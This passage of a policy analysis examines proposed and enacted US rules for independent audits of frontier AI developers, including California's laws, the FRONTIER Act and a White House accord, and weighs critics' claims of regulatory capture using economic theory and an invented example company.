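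The law expressly doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. A designated auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee is a reasonable market rate and doesn't depend on the result. Each year the auditor must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methods, including any changes to its governance or funding that could affect its independence. It doesn't have to report its findings about any particular company.

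A careful developer might still want such an audit to help show in court that it had behaved responsibly. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. But a developer that expects a bad result has good reason not to commission one.

The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, so the companies will have some influence over who qualifies to audit them.

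AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A registry should make auditors easier to find and compare, but on its own it doesn't create demand for audits.

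On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to carry out both laws faster. He also convened four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one of the proposals they were to consider would require frontier companies to host a verification organisation on site for regular audits and evaluations.

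Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November. His announcement calls for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, against baseline standards that the state would set. Neither the announcement nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a requirement to host embedded evaluators among the recommendations. Verifying a model throughout its training would need far more access than testing a finished product, but a verifier could do some of that work through scheduled visits.

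The experts were firmer about who the auditors should be, recommending that California license them and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or technical competence. They also recommend that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Assignment by the state would weaken that pressure, because auditors could no longer expect to get more business from a company by being lenient.

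The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, so the surcharge wouldn't make the auditors less dependent on the companies.

None of this is law yet. Newsom has raised the possibility of a special legislative session, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), and legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Any resulting law will probably need the signature of the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. He supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign, but that is weak evidence of whether he would support compulsory audits.

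### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines a compliance audit like Illinois's with a more demanding assessment by licensed verifiers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

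The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by revenue and AI development spending over the past three years. A "large" developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. If Halden has released Halden 5, and has had $300 million in revenue and spent $700 million on AI in each of the past three years, its totals are $900 million and $2.1 billion. That makes it a large developer, so it needs a yearly audit under the bill, although Illinois would exempt it.

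Like the Illinois audit, this yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and the company may choose its own auditor, who needs no license. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework. If those requirements were strict enough, Halden could no longer pass just by promising very little.

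A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the company follows them. To get a licence, the verifier would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for its tests and methods. The bill doesn't specify who pays the verifier, but presumably the developer would, since it retains the verifier.

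Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose Halden 5 has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. On a simple calculation, the expected loss is $10 billion. The model passes if the verifier expects benefits worth $30 billion but fails if it expects $5 billion, even though the risk is the same. Developers would therefore have an incentive to exaggerate benefits as well as play down risks. The bill doesn't prescribe a way to estimate either, so the outcome would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's rules and the verifier's methods.

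Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, sees that flexibility as a strength. It praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in law, and for letting licensed verifiers compete and improve their methods. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also reward lenient verifiers, because the bill lets the developer choose among those licensed.

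The bill does punish a bad choice of method after the fact. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Victims of catastrophic harm, however, could not sue a licensed verifier for carelessness. They would need clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury.

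Verifiers would report at least every six months. Suppose that Halden has grown into a very large developer, and that on 1 March its verifier reports that the company's safeguards are inadequate:

1. The verifier sends the report to Halden and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Halden can't negotiate the findings before the government sees them.
2. By 15 March, Halden must tell the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
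3. Within seven days of receiving Halden's response, the verifier must give an opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. By 31 March, Halden must send the government its own report, including that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted version of the verifier's findings.

The Under Secretary could request the full report and review any redaction that officials thought too broad. These powers would be stronger than those in Illinois, where officials may receive a redacted copy. The company would also have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would have to disclose in its report any serious limits on that access.

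Halden could be fined up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If it refused its verifier access for 60 days, it could owe $60 million. Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, however long the violation lasts. The bill doesn't list a penalty for rejecting the verifier's recommendations, but the Under Secretary's rules could require some corrections.

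If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance would be a crime.

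As introduced, the bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If Congress passed the bill in that form, it could displace Illinois's audits before the first one took place. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Trahan is working on a version that would displace only less stringent state laws. That version might still displace the Illinois audits, because the federal bill is stricter on access and fines.

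Trahan may advance her version without Obernolte. She would almost certainly have to do so in the next Congress, since any unpassed bill lapses when that Congress begins in January.

### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September is one page long, much shorter than any of these texts. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories were Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and, for OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman rather than Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but didn't sign. The accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

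Each company agrees to four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord gives outside assessors a narrow task. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it as calling for assessments of whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company designs the controls, they could pass such an assessment even if the company designed them to do too little. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will instead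 meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met company representatives and agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

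The dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But they leave companies only four weeks to find one, and the profession is already short of staff. A company that already works with an outside evaluator could meet the deadline by extending the contract, and the public might learn little about what the evaluator is allowed to examine. The meeting "adds heft" to the agreement, according to Semafor (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), and it does add some, but a company that misses a deadline still faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

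### Which rules the companies have backed

All six companies that the accord covers chose to sign it. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company also supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal requirement that outsiders assess AI developers' work. OpenAI's June blueprint had already drawn on the Illinois law.

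## The regulatory-capture objection

Some critics of the audit plans expect regulatory capture to produce rules that shut out rivals, while others expect rules too weak to matter. Both groups can draw on research that long predates the AI industry.

### Why an industry might ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation usually "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

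The state can force people to obey, which no company can do. According to Stigler, an industry may want to use that power to obtain a cash subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A cash subsidy draws in new firms that claim a share of it, so Stigler predicted that any industry with enough political influence would try to keep rivals out.

One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a single new long-distance carrier since its creation in 1938. Another was trucking, where the number of licensed carriers fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although freight traffic grew enormously.

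Rules that look like safety rules can also protect an industry from competition. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. A heavy truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so the difference makes sense mainly as protection for the railways. But Stigler also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if officials wanted to prevent damage, so the same set of rules can serve both an industry and the public.

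Voters tolerate costly favours to industry because each voter loses so little. Stigler estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or roughly $25 a person. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, but the oil companies had good reason to. Even fewer people would probably read the technical annex of an AI audit standard.

Stigler claimed only a "modicum" of evidence for his theory, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The theory also doesn't fit everything that happened later. ProMarket notes that the United States scrapped much of its regulation of airlines and trucking in the 1970s and early 1980s. If incumbents controlled those rules for their own benefit, it is hard to see why they lost them.

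### How a rule can hurt rivals more than it hurts the leader

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when this pays. They imagined a dominant firm surrounded by many small competitors. If a rule makes it dearer for the small firms to supply each extra customer, they cut their output and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost:

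k × (increase in rivals' marginal cost) > (increase in the leader's average cost)

Here k is the share of the rivals' extra cost that ends up in the market price. It is larger when customers have no good alternative and keep buying.

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, dominates its market. A new rule adds $6 a month to its rivals' cost of serving each extra customer, and half of that is passed on in the market price, so Halden can charge $3 more. If the rule raises Halden's own average cost by $1, Halden earns an extra $2 a month from every customer without improving its product. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may even shut out rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

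An audit doesn't fit this example well because its fee is mostly a fixed cost, about the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional models concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed fee does harm by making the whole business unprofitable, so that some firms leave and others never start. It gives a rival no reason to raise its price today. An audit costing $10 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, but only 0.5% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 billion.

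Salop and Scheffman also found that a cost increase that hits every firm equally can raise the profits of an industry that is already hard to enter. This requires marginal costs to rise by more than average costs, which an audit fee wouldn't cause. A shared limit on the pace of AI development, however, could save the leading companies some of the money they spend on racing one another, so the charge that they want a cartel is stronger against such a limit than against audits.

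### Sincere campaigners and profitable rules

Rules that favour an industry often have sincere supporters as well as self-interested ones. The economist Bruce Yandle named this alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and they didn't have to know or like the bootleggers.

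*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a polemic against AI regulation in the newsletter Malone News, finds the same pattern in the meat trade. Drawing on the economist Patrick Newman, it says the big Chicago meatpackers had backed federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* caused an outcry in 1906, they fought a proposal to make them pay for inspection, but not inspection itself. They won, so the Treasury kept paying the inspectors, and the new law extended the requirements to smaller competitors.

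This complicates the case for public funding of AI audits. If the state pays the auditor, a developer can't threaten to withhold the fee, but taxpayers cover a cost for some very rich companies. However, the meatpackers' motives don't show that inspection was a bad idea, since people who ate the meat may have benefited as well.

Motives alone can't prove capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask for evidence that a policy shifted from the public interest towards the industry's, and that the industry's efforts caused the shift. They also warn that people who look only for barriers to entry can miss corrosive capture, in which the rules get weaker.

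Nobody can yet meet that standard of proof for compulsory AI audits, because the first ones, in Illinois, are not due until 2028. The critics are making a forecast, and its strength depends on how plausible each step is.

### From a request for audits to a closed market

The objection doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. The table shows how a sincere request for audits could end up keeping a newcomer out of the market.

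| Step | Does it need a bad motive? |
|---|---|
| 1. A leading company asks the government to require audits. | No. Its managers may honestly fear what they are building. |
| 2. Officials ask the leading companies what to test and how. | No. Officials need expert help, and most of the experts work there. |
| 3. The standard comes to resemble what those companies already do. | No. Engineers tend to recommend methods they know. |
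| 4. The rule applies to a newcomer, because the threshold is low or the newcomer has grown. | No, unless a company lobbies for a threshold that will catch a particular rival. |
| 5. Complying takes a larger share of the newcomer's budget. | No. This is arithmetic. |
| 6. The newcomer gives up, or sells itself to a larger company. | No. |
| 7. Evidence shows that the rule adds no safety, and the leading companies defend it anyway. | Usually, though people are good at believing what suits them. |

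Hardly anyone disputes that officials would need the companies' help. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Even academics often depend on those companies for computing power, which influences the questions they study. Officials who wanted only to protect the public would therefore still end up consulting the companies.

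The claim that audit costs would drive newcomers out of the market is weaker. A newcomer that trains a frontier model already has to spend heavily. If it spends $1 billion a year, a $10 million audit adds 1%, which is unlikely to decide whether it survives. The fee would matter much more if the law also covered companies far from the frontier. A newcomer might suffer more from delay, or from a requirement it can't meet however much it spends, than from the fee.

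A requirement written with closed models in mind could rule out open-weight models without mentioning them. Under Amodei's plan, for example, the government could reverse the release of a dangerous model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off, but a company that has published the weights can't recall the copies. The developer of an open model might call this unfair, while a safety official might reply that the effect is intended, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can withdraw it.

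### Critics who expect a cartel

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has pressed the capture charge longer than most. In October 2025, as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He left that post in March 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), or in May, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He remained co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, so he made his later attacks as an adviser rather than as the official in charge of AI policy. He has also invested in SpaceX and Facebook, whose chief executives run companies that compete with Anthropic.

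In August, Sacks called Hassabis's proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that supports him, he said the "self" in "self-regulatory organisation" was a fig leaf. He argued that the body would be a new government regulator with the power to approve models, and that models would wait in line while China raced ahead.

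Sacks is right that the testing body Hassabis proposed could become a gatekeeper, since Hassabis wants its tests to become compulsory once they work. But they would be voluntary at first. Sacks also treated the plan as Amodei's, although Anthropic's own framework doesn't require approval before release. A queue for approval would be a problem only if lawmakers required approval before release.

Sacks made his broadest attack in a post on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they like without anyone's permission, an antitrust exemption, or evaluators to police the companies behind them. He says that if they insist on their preferred regulation first, he will conclude that they wanted regulatory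 capture all along.

This is a good argument against waiting for regulation before being cautious. Anthropic later delayed training its next flagship model without waiting for a law, which is roughly what Sacks had told it to do. The argument is weaker against any common rule, because even in a duopoly, a company that slows down alone can lose customers to the other, and antitrust law makes it risky for the two to agree on a pace. The argument about followers also depends on how far behind they are. If a rival can match today's best model within a few months, checking only the two leaders would protect the public for only those few months.

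Sacks argues that AI companies have a selfish reason to be careful even without regulation, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) adds that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with the harm a product does. A company looking for an advantage over small rivals would therefore prefer audits to lawsuits, and the article notes that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability.

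By late November, Amodei had said that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. The capture charge would be much stronger if he wanted audits to replace liability. But liability has limits, because it works best when someone survives to sue and the company can afford to pay, and neither is certain in the disasters Amodei describes.

The same article predicts that if Congress ties federal approval to the size of a model, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". This treats the threshold as a minimum that a company must meet before it can sell its model. Under the company leaders' plans, only companies above the threshold must undergo checks, so a start-up below it has fewer duties than Anthropic. The danger is greatest when a company grows just large enough to be covered, or if officials later lower the threshold.

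The article is more persuasive when it names Meta as the most exposed competitor. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it can afford an audit. Its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to the article, and compete with Anthropic and OpenAI by being free to download and alter. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* likewise describes open models as perhaps the biggest long-term threat to companies that sell access to closed ones. In Stigler's terms, open models are substitutes for closed ones, and an industry has an interest in rules that hold substitutes back.

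Several critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. That foundation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further, claiming that Anthropic's circle controls the whole network of institutions the regulation would rely on.

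Close ties are a reason to demand disclosure and to use evaluators without such ties. They don't show that METR has been lenient, and none of these articles identifies a finding that METR softened to help Anthropic. The AI safety field is small, so most people qualified to evaluate a frontier model have worked with, or taken money from, someone connected to a developer. Banning all such ties might leave no competent evaluators.

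### Investors, officials and foreign rivals

Investors in start-ups fear that the government itself wants an industry with few companies. Marc Andreessen, whose firm funds start-ups, says officials in the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government". According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), he says they advised him not to fund AI start-ups because the government would not allow them.

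This is one investor's recollection, and he says he is paraphrasing part of it. But officials might plausibly think that way, since a few large companies are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones, a point Altman made to the Senate in 2023. The incumbents and their regulator could come to share an interest in a small industry without making a deal.

Sacks also fears that officials would use the power to approve models to control what the models say. In November he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI, and that no company could release a frontier model until it had dealt with the department's complaints about "disinformation". This would be capture by politicians rather than by an industry. Any power to block a release carries this risk, but the government has already blocked models without a new law. In June the Commerce Department used export controls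 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted the restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

China's state press applies the objection to competition between countries. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes the Global Times as saying that Amodei's plan would hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious interest in opposing American rules that might slow Chinese companies, but it describes the same mechanism as Stigler's theory. The objection would apply most directly to Altman's idea of a US-led certification forum. China would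 have much less reason to object to an American audit that applied only to models sold in the United States.

### Critics who expect a rubber stamp

Other critics think the companies are asking for too little. In *Of course the government should regulate AI*, the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik argues that the AI industry welcomes regulation as long as it can design the rules itself. He cites the precedent of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency tycoon, who asked Congress in 2022 to put the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in charge of digital assets. Hiltzik says the crypto industry preferred this agency because it was underfunded and overworked, while the Securities and Exchange Commission was well funded and sceptical of crypto.

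The story shows how a request for regulation can be a way of avoiding it. Hiltzik suspects something similar in OpenAI's plan to make CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the main federal overseer. He worries that AI companies could come to control CAISI, because nearly all of them belong to a consortium on AI standards at its parent agency. But a consortium that admits nearly everyone is weak evidence that a few leading companies would control the centre. OpenAI's blueprint better supports his suspicion, because under it CAISI would test models but couldn't stop their release.

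Hiltzik has a stronger case against the White House accord, which he calls a pure endorsement of self-regulation. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* says that self-regulation is "tantamount today to no regulation" and calls for public licensing, independent testing and the legal power to stop a dangerous activity. The accord is the best example so far of what these critics fear, because nobody can enforce it and the companies will write the standards.

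Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes a related case in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Brookings Institution, 2026). An earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, warned that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners and leave society to deal with the consequences. On this view, a common rule protects careful companies from careless ones. Sacks would probably answer that the careful companies are writing the rule.

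Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the search for new rules distracts from existing ones. She points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies. She compares the industry's promises with Meta's attempts to govern itself from around 2018, which she thinks served mainly to keep the government away. She writes that jury trials have since revealed that Meta concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

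She is less fair when she says that Amodei proposed letting the companies police themselves. His June plan called for compulsory outside tests. But the voluntary measures have come first, and if Congress never acts, they may be the only part of the plan that is carried out. An industry can weaken regulation by offering a substitute that makes a law seem less urgent.

### How the companies and their allies reply

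Anthropic responds to the charge of shutting out rivals mainly by pointing out that the laws it has supported exempt smaller developers. Its own framework would cover only companies with very large revenue or research spending. This is a strong reply to the claim that audits would crush ordinary start-ups. It is weaker for a company just above the threshold, and a later Congress could still lower the threshold.

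Exemptions also fit Stigler's theory better than either side tends to admit. He observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because legislators care about votes as well as sales. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest could import 3.8%. An incumbent that wants a law may have to offer small firms better terms to get it passed. The exemption could therefore be a political concession, a sign of good faith, or both, but it protects small firms either way.

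Amodei can also point out that the cost would fall first on companies like his. Anthropic has delayed a training run and admitted embedded evaluators, while many of its competitors have done neither. A six-week delay is expensive in a fast-moving market, which counts against the idea that the company only pretends to care about safety. But Salop and Scheffman argue that a leading company can benefit from a rule that costs it money, so long as its rivals lose more. Testing whether this applies to Anthropic would require comparing the burden on Anthropic with the burden on the next company behind it, under the exact rule that Anthropic supports.

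The case for testing doesn't depend on the companies' word. In 2023, Gary Marcus, a scientist and persistent critic of the industry, asked the Senate for tests before release. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he welcomes Hassabis's plan but insists on independent experts, because he thinks neither the government nor the large companies should make the decisions alone. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a real event, regardless of people's motives for discussing it.

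This refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger, but the capture objection still stands, because Yandle's bootleggers succeeded because of the Baptists' sincerity. Alberto similarly thinks that Amodei is mostly honest and was calling for regulation before he had the power to shape it, but will still try to sway governments towards his own vision. A legislator deciding on an audit law doesn't need to settle whether Amodei is sincere.

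Industry involvement also has a practical defence. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear companies created an institute whose experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) credits the institute with making the industry safer and argues that it worked because the industry supplied the best experts. Inspectors who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. The article's author, who sits on the institute's advisory board, distinguishes this kind of learning from binding rules and penalties, which are a job for the government. He also says firms regulate themselves mainly because they fear disaster or harsher rules. AI companies have less to fear from the government if they think Congress can't pass a law.

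### Why one remedy won't answer both complaints

A legislator who worries about barriers to entry would raise the thresholds, keep the standard simple, allow several ways to meet it and make the rule expire unless Congress renews it. Concern about weak checks would lead to almost the reverse, with broader coverage, more demanding tests, stronger powers and requirements that are hard to avoid.

If Congress learned that Halden's auditor had been too lenient, it could require a second auditor to repeat all the work, which would make it harder for Halden to hide a fault. But at $10 million per audit, the requirement would also double a smaller rival's bill to $20 million. Congress could exempt the rival from both audits, but then neither auditor would check the rival's models, even if one were dangerous.

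Worse, the two failures can occur together. An audit might require thousands of pages of records, which would overwhelm a small company, and still never test whether the model can break into a network. Cutting the useless paperwork would help newcomers without making anyone less safe. It is harder to decide what to do about requirements that do some good but also cost money.

A central audit fund could ease part of the conflict. If every developer paid into it in proportion to revenue, the small rival would pay less than Halden for an equally demanding audit, and neither would pay its auditor directly. The fund wouldn't address delays or rules that open-weight models can't satisfy, and it wouldn't stop the companies from writing a weak standard that even an independent auditor would have to apply.

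Critics on both sides agree more about liability. Sacks, Townhall and Lina Khan all want product liability to discipline the companies, though Khan also wants compulsory testing, independent supervision and the power to break up the largest firms. Keeping the right to sue alongside any audit would meet a demand from each side and prevent a company from using a lenient audit to avoid liability.

The camps disagree most about who should hold power. Sacks distrusts a new agency because the companies or politicians might control it. David Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society to help shape the rules, so that the industry isn't the only organised group influencing them. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency responsible for both safety testing and competition. An official there who approved an expensive test would also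 have to answer for its effect on newcomers. The agency would still need people who understand frontier models, and for now most of them work for the companies it would regulate.

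## What the companies have lobbied for and against

Since 2024, AI companies and their investors have mostly lobbied to soften rules or to keep states from making them. An effort to weaken checks would include attempts to delete audits, delay them or remove their consequences. A company trying to shut out rivals would ask for low thresholds and for duties that small developers struggle to meet, but there is little sign of anyone asking for rules that would cover small developers.

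### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California came close to adopting a stricter audit requirement than any state has enacted since. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Starting in 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing such a model, according to a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors.

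The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which warned of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry". OpenAI (2024) came out against it on 21 August. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal policy instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. He was defending his own bill, but if he was right, OpenAI objected more to state regulation than to the audits. The practical effect was much the same, because Congress still hasn't passed the federal law that OpenAI preferred.

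Anthropic bargained. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered its support if lawmakers made a long list of changes. Several of them bore on audits or thresholds:

- Abolish the Frontier Model Division.
- Let the state act before any harm occurred only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a safety plan, made false statements about it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would decide what the plan contained.
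- Expect less precision and reproducibility in the test procedures that developers had to describe.
- Give developers 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours.
- Let a state agency raise the threshold for coverage.

The first four requests would have weakened the bill. The change to test procedures matters for audits because an auditor who can't repeat a test has to trust the company's result. But the last request is evidence against the kind of capture that raises barriers to entry, since an agency that can only raise a threshold can't use it to catch smaller rivals. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices and that the state might lock the industry into poor ones. In return, it offered more liability after a disaster, with a developer sharing the blame for a catastrophe if its poor safety plan had contributed to it.

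The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that lawmakers accepted many of these changes and that Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. The amendments abolished the division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. On 21 August, the day OpenAI came out against the bill, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs". According to Anthropic, developers would still have to undergo audits but wouldn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Under those terms, Halden could have released its model over its auditor's objections unless the attorney general persuaded a court to stop it.

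Even so, Anthropic listed the audit provisions first among its remaining worries. It thought the state's binding requirements for auditors could produce "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if officials handled them well, but could draw audits away from the core safety questions if they did not. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

This is the clearest case of a softened audit duty, but it is hard to say who softened it. Anthropic didn't mention the certificate in its July letter, and many others were also lobbying.

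### New York and the campaign against Alex Bores

Anthropic supports the AI laws that California and New York have passed, while OpenAI wants regulation only at the federal level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Neither state's frontier law requires a yearly audit, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence of what it wants from auditors. Despite its preference for federal regulation, OpenAI had backed some state legislation before it endorsed a federal audit requirement in September, according to CBS News.

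In November 2025, while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature, a political committee called Leading the Future began a multimillion-dollar campaign to keep the bill's lead sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, out of Congress. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports and banned the release of "high-risk" models. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) quotes the committee's complaint that "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" would help China.

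Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums in federal races. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, though according to the Los Angeles Times, the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

### Preemption

The companies now disagree more about whether states may go further than Congress than about audits. Saxena reports that in September, Representative Sam Liccardo named third-party auditing as one of the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already support.

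A federal law can act as a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or as a floor, which they may build on. Suppose Congress requires a yearly audit and lets each AI company choose its auditor. California then decides to assign auditors itself, an idea its own experts have asked it to consider. If the federal law is a floor, California can assign auditors who have no obligations to the companies, but if it is a ceiling, the companies will keep choosing their own.

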